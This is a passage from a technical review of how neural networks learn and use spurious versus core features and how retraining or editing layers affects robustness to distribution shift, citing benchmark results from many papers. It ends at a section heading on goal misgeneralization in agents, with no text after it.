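FeAT keeps adding features to one extractor, while Rich Feature Construction trains a new network in each round. The next table compares the features from both methods with standard ones. For the coloured digits, Chen and colleagues froze the extractor and applied invariant risk minimization. The last two columns show worst-group accuracy after DFR.

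| Features | Digits, shape right 75% of the time | Digits, shape right 90% of the time | CivilComments, DFR | Satellite images, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.8% | 73.8% | 77.3% | 42.0% |
| Rich Feature Construction | 70.3% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 43.3% |
| FeAT | 70.6% | 82.3% | 77.3% | 43.5% |

FeAT helped considerably when the last layer was trained only on the training domains. With DFR, its advantage over standard features was at most 1.6 points on the five datasets tested, so FeAT improves feature quality very little by Izmailov and colleagues' measure. FeAT also has to be stopped in time, because a third round on the first digit task reduced test accuracy from 71% to 10%.

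### When the stronger feature grows much faster

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite result in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, using a core feature that always predicts the label. Each input has several patches, one containing the core feature at strength b_c and another containing the spurious feature at a much greater strength b_s. The neurons cube their weighted sums, which changes how features grow.

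If x is the weight that a neuron gives to a feature, each training step changes it approximately as follows:

x ← x + ηAx²

The growth factor A is about b_c³ for the core feature and at least b_s³(2λ−1) for the spurious one, where λ is again the share of examples in which the shortcut works. Because growth depends on x², a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Suppose both weights start at 0.01, with b_c = 0.5, b_s = 1 and λ = 0.95, so the growth factors are 0.125 and 0.9. In continuous time, the spurious weight would reach infinity by ηt ≈ 111, where t is the number of steps. The core weight would have risen only to 0.0116 by then.

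Deng and colleagues proved a similar result for the whole network. When the network has learned the spurious feature, its weights on the core feature are still about as small as they were at the start of training, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The theorem covers training only up to that point, so it does not rule out the network learning the core feature later.

Their analysis predicts that the network will learn the spurious feature first whenever b_c³ < b_s³(2λ−1). At λ = 0.95, this holds even if the core feature is only 4% weaker. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first despite the skewed data.

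On balanced data 2λ − 1 is zero, so the spurious feature has no initial gradient. *Progressive data expansion* (PDE) uses this fact to give the core feature a head start:

1. Draw equally many examples from every group and train the network on this small set. On Waterbirds it would hold 224 pictures.
2. Add a small random sample of the remaining training data, train for a while, and repeat.
3. Keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

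The training uses momentum, so each update also includes a running average of earlier gradients. This should help the core feature keep growing when skewed data are added. Deng and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy averaged 2.8 points higher than with the best earlier method, and that training was up to ten times faster. They measured accuracy on whole networks, so the gain may come from better features, better weights on them, or both.

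### What determines whether the network learns the core feature

The four results are easier to reconcile once their assumptions are side by side.

| Paper | Core feature | Activation | Training period | Core feature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Parity, always right | ReLU | Long runs on fresh data | Learned, after a delay |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | XOR, always right | ReLU | As long as XOR alone would need | Not learned if the minority's share shrinks |
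| Chen and colleagues | Single direction, sometimes wrong | Linear in the main theorem | From the first step | Learned, but less than the spurious one |
| Deng and colleagues | Single direction, always right but weak | Cubic | Until the network learns the shortcut | Hardly changed |

The activation largely determines how early the core feature appears. It grows immediately with a linear activation but stays small for a long time with a cubic one. In the ReLU networks, complex features also appear later, because the first gradient for a high-degree parity is tiny.

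Whether the network learns the core feature depends mainly on how long training continues while the exceptions still have a substantial loss. Qiu and colleagues keep the share of exceptions constant and train for long enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar let the share shrink and stop after the time needed to learn XOR without a shortcut, and Deng and colleagues stop even earlier. In the example with cubic neurons, the core weight would take off at ηt = 800 if nothing slowed it. If the factor of 0.19 for λ = 0.95 also applied there, the core weight would take off at about ηt = 4,200, long after the spurious weight, which took off at ηt = 111.

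Fresh data matter because a network trained on a fixed set of exceptions can memorize them and end this process early, as in Puli and colleagues' example. The loss on the exceptions then falls almost to zero, and the gradient that would have built the core feature disappears. Memorization, along with the small number of pictures, may help explain why networks that start from random weights fail to learn the birds in Waterbirds, which has only 240 exceptions. Pretraining avoids the slow stage. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained image networks relied little on the shortcut throughout training, even when the correlation was strong.

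## Which layers must change for which kind of shift

Last-layer retraining can use a core feature only if the feature reaches the final representation. A network might compute the feature in its middle layers and discard it later, or new images might look so different that the early layers no longer process them properly. In either case, earlier layers must change.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested which layers are worth changing. They trained a network on plenty of data from one distribution (the source), then trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on a small labelled sample from another (the target). In *surgical fine-tuning*, only a few neighbouring layers change. Write the network as f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, where layer fᵢ has weights θᵢ, and let S be the set of chosen layers. The method minimizes the loss on the target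 sample over the weights θᵢ with i in S and keeps the other weights fixed. Last-layer retraining is the case S = {n}, and full fine-tuning is S = {1, …, n}. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning early layers while freezing the later ones, which is less common.

### Three kinds of shift

They sorted the differences between source and target into three main kinds:

- In an *input-level shift*, the pictures show the same things but look different. CIFAR-C consists of CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur, frost or other corruptions.
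- In a *feature-level shift*, the classes stay the same but contain different subclasses. In Entity-30, for example, the class "vegetables" contains some vegetables in the source and others in the target.
- In an *output-level shift*, the pictures contain the same features, but the relation between features and label changes. Waterbirds and CelebA belong here, with the skewed training set as the source and a set with equal groups as the target.

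Lee and colleagues divided each ResNet into three or four blocks of layers plus the last layer. The target samples contained 1,000 images for each corruption in CIFAR-C, 1,500 for Entity-30, and 400 each for Waterbirds and CelebA (100 per group). The table shows accuracy on new target images.

| Dataset | No adaptation | All layers tuned | Best single part tuned | Which part was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
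| CIFAR-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | A middle block |
| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The paper calls all of these average accuracies, but the Waterbirds and CelebA figures appear to be worst-group accuracies. A classifier that always followed the background would label half of a balanced set correctly.

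Tuning all the layers gained 21 to 56 points, and choosing the right part to tune added another 2 to 4. On CIFAR-C, the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the target sample grew.

Two datasets with natural shifts fit the pattern less closely. Both experiments used a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. For Camelyon17, which contains tumour images from several hospitals, Lee and colleagues tuned the model on 100 images from a new hospital. Tuning the embedding layer, which converts patches of the image into vectors, gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers and 86.2% for no tuning. This is consistent with an input-level shift, since hospitals differ in lighting and image processing. For FMoW, which contains satellite images of land use, the target was Africa. Tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers, 36.9% for the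 last layer alone and 35.5% for no tuning.

The FMoW sample held just 62 images, one per class, so the poor result for the last layer doesn't show that the features were missing. Last-layer retraining had helped more in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, which used a full validation set.

### Repairing damage in a known place

With real data, nobody knows in advance which layers cause the errors, so Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. They then tuned each part in turn on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

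| Part tuned | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All layers | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Tuning the damaged part restored accuracy to about 92% every time. Tuning all layers did almost as well, except when the damage was in the first block.

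In the last column, where the noise was in the last layer, tuning block 3 worked as well as tuning the last layer itself, because block 3 could adjust its output to suit the damaged weights. A successful repair in one block is therefore weak evidence that the fault was in that block. Tuning the last layer was much worse at compensating for damage in earlier parts, reaching at most 62%. Success with the last layer alone is more informative because it requires a representation that already separates the classes.

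### What the first and last layers can undo

Lee and colleagues proved two propositions that explain the extreme cases. Both propositions concern a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last layer and φ is the ReLU function. Training on the source has produced weights B̂ and v̂ that make no errors on it.

First, suppose the target inputs are x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the labels stay the same. Some changes in brightness and some kinds of blur have this form. Replacing the first layer with B = B̂A⁻¹ undoes the change, because BAx = B̂x. Changing only the last layer may not be enough. For example, if the entries of B̂x are all positive for every picture and A reverses the sign of every input, the entries become negative and the ReLU turns them into zeros. Every picture then has the same representation, so no choice of v can separate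 them.

If the inputs stay the same and the labels become y′ = ty for some number t, setting the last layer to v = tv̂ gives the right answers. Changing only the first layer may fail. For example, if t = −1 and all entries of v̂ are positive, the network cannot output a negative number, whatever B is.

CIFAR-Flip, which renumbers each of the ten classes from y to 9 − y, is the closest match to the second case among the real datasets. Tuning only the last layer reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for tuning all layers.

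Neither proposition covers a change in a spurious correlation. Between the skewed and balanced Waterbirds pictures, only the frequency of each combination of bird and background changes. The pictures are not transformed, and "waterbird" means the same in both sets. Whether a new last layer is enough depends on what information the earlier layers have kept, which the propositions do not settle.

### Why tuning every layer can do harm

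A network with more adjustable layers can represent everything that a network with fewer can, so a lack of capacity can't explain why full tuning does worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives part of the explanation, based on networks tuned on one distribution and tested on another.

In the theory, the network is linear, f(x) = vᵀBx, and B starts from good pretrained features. Each tuning example changes B only along the direction of its own input, so B stays the same in directions that no example covers. But the last layer v applies to every input, so changing it also changes the network's output in the directions where B stayed the same.

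Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained extractor already computes x₁ + x₂. The last layer is a single weight v, which starts at zero, and x₂ = 0 in all the tuning examples. If the extractor is frozen, training gives v = 1, which is right for every input. If both parts change, the extractor becomes b₁x₁ + x₂, and training stops when vb₁ = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps b₁² − v² at its starting value of 1, so it ends at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The network is still right on the tuning examples, but it gives x₂ only 79% of the correct weight.

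Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. To avoid it, they recommend fitting the last layer first and then tuning the whole network. In the example, v would then start at 1, so the loss would already be zero and tuning would change nothing. They compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts. The first column of results uses new data from the tuning distribution, and the second uses the shifted data.

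| Method | Tuning distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full tuning with early stopping still did worse than tuning only the last layer, averaging 61.3% accuracy against 67.1%, even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted test data. But full tuning did better on the two datasets that closely copied the original one, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer.

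Lee and colleagues adapted this argument to tuning on the target itself. In their theorem, half of the target inputs lie in directions new to the network, and the sample is too small to cover all the old ones. Tuning only the first layer learns the new directions and preserves the old ones, because v stays fixed. Full tuning has to change v to fit the new directions, which spoils some of the old directions that the sample misses. The proof assumes a linear network whose representation has a single entry.

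Updating all layers can do much more damage when there are no labels. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues adapted a transformer to corrupted ImageNet pictures as they arrived, by making its predictions for altered copies of each picture more confident and consistent. Accuracy was 46.5% before adaptation. It fell to 1.8% when they updated all layers and rose to 49.0% when they updated only the first block.

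### Choosing the layers automatically

Trying every block takes as many training runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper guide in the gradients. For each set of weights θ with gradient g, they calculated the *relative gradient norm*:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

A high value means that the target data produce large gradients for those weights relative to the weights' size. On each pass through the data, the method rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result, so layers with low values hardly change.

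In the noise experiment, the method gave the damaged block the highest learning rates, and accuracy was at least 92.0% wherever the noise was. On Entity-30 it scored 80.6%, between tuning the full network and tuning the best single block. On Waterbirds and CelebA it scored 88.0% and 82.2%, the same as full tuning, so it gained none of the advantage of tuning only the last layer. The gradient seems to be a poor guide to which layers to tune for spurious correlations, perhaps because it measures how much changing a layer could reduce the loss on the small sample, not whether the change would carry over to new images.

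*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) later reported a negative result that also calls for caution. A diagnostic method had picked three of a network's seven groups of layers for correction, and accuracy had improved. But the chosen set ranked only 11th among all 35 possible sets of three, no better than a random choice. The differences were all tiny, about 0.2 points of accuracy in either direction, so the result is mainly a warning that any claim about which layers to correct needs a comparison with other choices.

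### Core features lost before the last layer

Tuning the last layer worked best on Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests a feature-use failure but doesn't establish one. With only 400 pictures, tuning the last layer could work best because it has the fewest weights to overfit. This could happen even if the extractor had lost part of the core feature, since so few pictures may not be enough to rebuild it. Comparing the resulting accuracy with what a network trained without the shortcut could reach gives better evidence.

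Poor accuracy after retraining is also ambiguous, because the network may never have computed the core feature, or may have computed it and dropped it before the final representation. Both are feature-learning failures, but the second is easier to repair because a new classifier can read the feature from an earlier layer. Training can also suppress a feature more in some layers than in others, as Hermann and Lampinen found for shape.

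Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested whether later layers lose useful information by fitting a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network. They first used labelled data from the shifted distribution, as DFR does. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.9% from the final representation and 94.0% from the layer before it, so the end of the network had lost no useful information about the birds. However, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the final representation by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on a version of CelebA with several shortcuts. The results were similar when they controlled for the size of the representations. With vision transformers, the advantage on coloured digits was only 1.1 points.

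They then fitted the classifiers to the original skewed training data and used shifted data only to choose the layer.

| Dataset | Final representation, worst group | Best earlier layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| CelebA with several shortcuts | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The tie in the first test rules out missing information as the cause of the gap on Waterbirds. Uselis and Oh attribute the gap to the final layers treating familiar and new examples differently. For minority groups in both versions of CelebA, new pictures lay further from the training pictures in the final representation than in earlier ones. A classifier fitted to the training pictures then works poorly on new ones, as Kirichenko and colleagues had also noticed. A better score from an earlier layer can mean either that the final layers lost the core feature or that they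 made the training examples unrepresentative. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test with balanced, held-out data.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combined all the layers in one classifier. Their method extends DFR:

1. Train the network on the skewed data in the standard way, then freeze it.
2. Join the features from every layer into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to it on balanced data. A *group lasso* penalty charges for the combined size of all the weights attached to a feature, which drives the weights of unhelpful features toward zero.
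3. Rank the features by the size of their weights and keep the top few percent.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the selected features, again on balanced data.

They compared it with ordinary DFR on a ResNet-50, averaging over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion photographs.

| Dataset | DFR, worst group | All layers, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% |
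| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gains on CelebA and HAM10000 fit the idea that useful attributes disappear before the last layer, but they are modest. On HAM10000, the 2.4-point gain is about as large as the variation between runs. On CelebA, the new score almost matches the 88.3% Kirichenko and colleagues reported for ordinary DFR, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The method also has more settings to tune.

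When Hameed and colleagues selected features using balanced data, most came from the later layers, so there was no large set of core features available only in the early layers. More came from early layers when the data were unbalanced, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. If they are right, access to every layer is a disadvantage unless the data are balanced.

For some shortcuts, much more of the network than the last layer has to change. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network left most of its reliance on texture in place, so not every spurious correlation is an output-level shift.

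### Tests on larger transformers

The advantage of tuning only part of a network shrinks with better training and larger models. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiments on two natural shifts with AdamW, an optimizer that suits vision transformers better. On Camelyon17, the network then scored 96.2% with no adaptation, above the best result of any repair in the first experiment, and tuning the embedding layer added only 0.7 points. On the satellite images, the choice of layers barely affected a larger transformer, which scored 52.9% with all layers tuned, 52.4% with the last three blocks and 52.3% with the last layer.

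Larger models can still hold more usable information in their middle layers than at the end. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted over 144,000 linear classifiers to the representations of 15 vision models and 9 language models. In the language models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, classifiers usually worked best 50% to 70% of the way through. Classifiers at a fixed 60% depth beat those on the final output by 2.4 points on average.

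Odonnat and colleagues fitted classifiers to the layers of vision models using clean pictures, then tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption got stronger, the best layer for classification moved earlier. But when they fine-tuned a vision model on the task, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers. A network trained on the task itself may therefore gain less from its earlier layers than a general-purpose model does. These experiments used ordinary classification tasks, not spurious correlations, and the vision models with the most pretraining gained least from earlier layers.

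Robot-control models allow a closer test of the link between shift and layer because they have separate parts for vision, language and action. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026, *Not All Layers Need Tuning*) tuned each part of five such models separately and measured how far its weights moved relative to their size. Changes in lighting and colour mostly affected the vision encoder, and reworded instructions mostly affected the language model. New objects affected the vision encoder and the part that produces the actions. The pattern was the same in all five models, which ranged from 93 million to 7 billion parameters.

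Tuning only the most affected part was not always enough. Syed and colleagues combined all their shifts and gave each method the same number of new weights to train. In the largest model, putting all the new weights in the most affected part gave a success rate of 56.1%. Spreading them evenly gave 62.4%, and dividing them according to each part's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% of full tuning. A combined shift is a hard test for tuning any single part. On a real robot with reworded instructions, a small set of new weights in the late language layers succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 22 for full tuning and 5 without any tuning.

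One failure in language models is closer to having a skill but not using it properly. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-32B English instructions with questions in another language. On a test of general knowledge, the model answered 60.5% of the questions correctly but used the intended language in only 8.4% of its replies. The table shows the effect of tuning different layers on about 2,000 examples from business subjects and testing on other subjects.

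| Layers tuned | Intended language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |

Changing the last two layers was enough to correct the language, while changing random layers destroyed the model's ability to answer. Tuning all the layers still scored 4 points higher on correct answers, so changing only the last two did not achieve all of the improvement.

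Some shifts require changes throughout a transformer or similar network. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate solutions to physics equations. When the geometry changed, tuning only the normalization and output layers was no better than training from scratch.

The choice of layers also cannot make up for the wrong data. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a transformer for chest X-rays relied on annotations in the corners of 123 test images. It still did so in 122 of them after researchers tuned its last two layers on further X-rays, and in 121 after they tuned all twelve. The tuning images had the same kind of annotations, so relying on them still helped reduce the loss.

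## Testing feature use by editing the network

Last-layer retraining cannot show whether the original classifier used the core feature, because it replaces that classifier's weights. A more direct test is to keep the original weights, remove the spurious feature inside the network, and check whether the core feature then determines the output.

In the earlier two-entry example, z₁ represents the bird and z₂ the background. If the last layer has weights 1 and 3, setting z₂ to zero changes the score of a waterbird on land from −2 to 1, which is correct. If the weights are 0 and 3, the same edit leaves a score of zero, and the classifier can only guess. So the edit shows that only the first classifier was using the bird.

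### Switching off gender in a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model that stayed frozen.

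To remove gender, one first has to find it. Single neurons rarely have a clear meaning, so Marks and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is its strength for this input, which is zero for most directions. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the sum misses. Training penalizes both the error and the total strength, which keeps the number of active directions small. (Researchers usually call these directions features, but "units" avoids confusion with core and spurious features.)

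The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each unit were set to zero, and keep the units with large effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each unit most strongly and judge whether it is relevant to the task. One unit responded to words associated with women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so it was marked for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so it stayed.
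3. Set the irrelevant units, 55 in this case, to zero for every input. The classifier's weights do not change.
4. As an option, refit the logistic regression on the original skewed biographies.

The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male, so 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender. In half of the test set, gender points to the wrong profession. The paper does not report accuracy on these exceptions, but it equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points.

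| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| 55 units chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

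Before the edit, the classifier followed gender in about three quarters of the exceptions. After the edit, with its weights unchanged, it gave the right profession in 84.5% of them. The original classifier must therefore have been using information about profession, but gender usually outweighed it. This is a feature-use failure, but the language model never trained on the skewed biographies, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would learn the core feature from such data.

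Refitting brought the classifier close to the one trained on balanced data. But refitting may also have given weight to information about profession that the original classifier ignored, so the result before refitting is better evidence of what the original classifier used.

SHIFT needs a person who can recognize an irrelevant unit, but it doesn't need balanced labels, and nobody has to know the spurious feature in advance. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) cites an argument that core and spurious features cannot in general be separated perfectly without outside information. In SHIFT, that information comes from the person's understanding of the task. The person also needs units with a clear meaning. Human raters gave the most influential units in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons.

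### Incomplete edits and damage to the core feature

An edit may leave part of the spurious feature in place. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned SHIFT into a test for comparing over 200 sparse autoencoders. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the edit recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none. The test does not refit the classifier. On this scale, the profession accuracies above would give SHIFT a score of (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

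When Karvonen and colleagues switched off a fixed number of units, most types of autoencoder scored worse as the number of available units grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. One likely reason is that large autoencoders split a concept into many narrow units. Another is that a general unit can miss some cases. For example, a unit for words that begin with S might respond to 95% of them, while other units cover the rest. If an edit fails to improve a classifier, the spurious feature may have survived in units that the edit left on.

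Refitting can then bring the shortcut back. In the earlier log-odds example, the bird entry was right 90% of the time and had a weight of 2.20. If an edit left a trace of the background that matched the label in 92% of the training data, a new last layer would give that trace a weight of ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44, and the background would still outweigh the bird. Something similar could have happened when Marks and colleagues refitted their classifier, since gender predicted the label perfectly in the refitting data. But gender accuracy fell slightly, so the classifier did not rebuild the shortcut. Gender may still have been decodable, because gender accuracy measures only how closely the classifier's answers match gender.

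The opposite problem is removing too much. Suppose an edit deletes a background direction u of length 1 from the representation:

z′ = z − (u·z)u

If the bird's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u, a last layer that reads the bird along its own direction receives only 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the original signal. Marks and colleagues warn that their edit can disrupt the intended feature in a similar way, so they offer the refitting step. Their results show little sign of this where gender and profession agreed as in training. Accuracy there, calculated from the table in the same way as for the exceptions, was 92.5% after the edit, almost the same as the 92.4% for the classifier trained on balanced data. On the exceptions it was 9 points lower, which could reflect damage, remaining gender information or a low original weight on profession.

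How researchers choose units can make such damage more likely. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses labels for the spurious attribute to select units that are more active, on average, when the attribute is present than when it is absent. On the Waterbirds training set, this rule could select a unit that responds only to waterbirds, since waterbirds appear in 85% of the pictures with water and under 2% of those with land. The paper chooses its threshold to limit the harm to other groups, but comparing pictures of the same bird type on both backgrounds would address the cause, which is the correlation between bird and background.

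Results can also depend on which autoencoder is used. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same vision model from different random seeds and matched their units by direction. Removing a unit had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing its match in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of units.

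### Searching for a less biased subnetwork

Researchers can also edit a network by removing weights instead of units. In the parity experiments described earlier, core and spurious features were mostly in different neurons. In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which weights to remove, so researchers search for them.

Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues searched for subnetworks within a trained network in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021). Park, Lee and colleagues describe the method in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) and report that it found subnetworks less susceptible to spurious features. The method freezes the trained weights, gives each one a probability of being kept, and adjusts these probabilities to minimize the usual loss plus a penalty for keeping many weights.

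The search needs enough examples in which the spurious feature fails. Otherwise weights that carry the shortcut also reduce the loss, so the search has a reason to keep them. In a simplified model, Park and colleagues derived an upper limit on the training error that falls as the following sum grows:

π_core + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ

Here π_core and πᵢ are the probabilities of keeping the core weight and the i-th spurious weight, αᵢ is the size of that spurious weight relative to the core one, and p is the correlation strength. Keeping the spurious weights helps unless p = ½.

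Their results are consistent with this. On coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, accuracy on balanced test data was 62.4% after standard training, 61.0% with the earlier search, and 93.4% with Park and colleagues' own version, which gives more weight to likely exceptions. With 5% exceptions, the figures were 95.2%, 95.2% and 98.0%. Their version needs no labels for the spurious feature because it treats the errors of a deliberately biased network as the exceptions. It also fine-tunes the remaining weights, but pruning contributed to the result on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 79.3% with pruning and 67.9% without it.

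Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, also started from a biased network, but they grouped the training pictures by the network's representations instead of using its errors to find the exceptions. They used these clusters to draw a more balanced sample, then searched for a subnetwork that brings pictures of one class together across clusters and separates pictures within a cluster. This requires no labels for the spurious feature, but the clusters have to reflect it. With eight clusters on CelebA they did, since labelling each picture with the most common gender in its cluster was right for 97.3% of the pictures.

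Le and colleagues pruned about half the weights and fine-tuned the rest on the balanced sample, which raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 49.7% to 89.7%. They conclude that a biased network contains a subnetwork that uses only core features. When they compared the steps on a smaller network, the results supported this conclusion less strongly.

| Search for a subnetwork | Fine-tuning on the balanced sample | CelebA, worst group |
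|---|---|---|
| None | Last layer | 79.5% |
| None | All layers | 78.9% |
| Ordinary loss | Remaining weights | 41.8% |
| Loss that breaks up the clusters | None | 43.7% |
| Loss that breaks up the clusters | Remaining weights | 89.6% |

The subnetwork scored only 43.7% before fine-tuning, about the same as the original network, so removing weights had not been enough to make the output depend mainly on hair colour. Fine-tuning then changed the remaining weights using new balanced examples, so it could have taught the network the core feature or only given more influence to a feature it had already learned. Searching for the subnetwork still helped, because fine-tuning the full network on the same sample reached only about 79%.

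Even a subnetwork that works without fine-tuning would need a control, because a search that decides whether to keep each of millions of weights is a form of learning from labelled examples. As with probes, one could repeat the search on a network with random weights to see how much of the subnetwork's performance could come from the search alone.

The method was less successful on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.5%, compared with 91.5% for DFR. When *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* applied it to a CLIP model, worst-group accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary last layer.

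### Blocking a feature during training

Researchers can also block a spurious feature during training. In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) identify directions for an unwanted concept in a language model's activations and project them out during fine-tuning, with the same kind of operation as the formula for z′ above. Someone has to recognize the unwanted directions, but the training data can stay the same. The method tests what a model learns when those directions are blocked, rather than what an already trained model was using. The risk that the model rebuilds the shortcut is greater than in SHIFT, because the shortcut would still reduce the loss and the layers being trained could learn to represent it along another direction.

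For vision-language models, which match pictures with text, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* trains the image encoder to ignore backgrounds. It builds on the finding that the representation of a full picture is roughly the sum of one for the object and one for the background. The cosine similarity between the two sides averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, but 0.66 for DINOv2. The method does not delete background directions. Instead, it retrains the encoder in two steps:

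1. Paste a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the original encoder's representations. The object's part is the same every time, while the differences between backgrounds largely cancel out. The result is the object's *anchor*.
2. Train the encoder to give a representation close to that anchor whatever background the object appears on.

An ordinary last layer fitted to the skewed Waterbirds data then gave the worst-group accuracies below. In the control, the encoder was trained on the same pasted pictures, but with class labels instead of anchors.

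| Encoder | Waterbirds, 95% correlation | Waterbirds, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP, control | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP, anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, original | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2, control | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2, anchors | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With the background largely blocked, the last layer relied on the bird even when no training picture broke the correlation. DFR had already reached 91.3% with the original CLIP encoder at 95% correlation, so that encoder represented the birds well even without the extra training. But the method also trains the encoder on pictures of birds and scenes from the same collections that Waterbirds uses. For CLIP, the control achieved about 70% of the improvement at both correlation strengths, so much of the gain may come from training on these pictures. That is a harder way to explain the result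 of a test on real photographs, where the encoder was trained on vehicles but not trucks, and worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks still rose by 30 points.

Another experiment shows that blocking the background can destroy core information. Replacing the anchors with two random directions, one for each class, still gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on pasted pictures, but accuracy fell as low as 11.7% on real-world tasks. The anchors evidently preserve information about the object that the encoder would otherwise lose.

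The method needs no group labels, but its users must know that the background is the spurious feature and be able to cut out the objects. With as few as 50 cut-outs, worst-group accuracy was within 3 points of the accuracy with the full set, if each cut-out appeared on enough backgrounds. The method would not work on CelebA, because the spurious feature there is part of the person and cannot be cut away.

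## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

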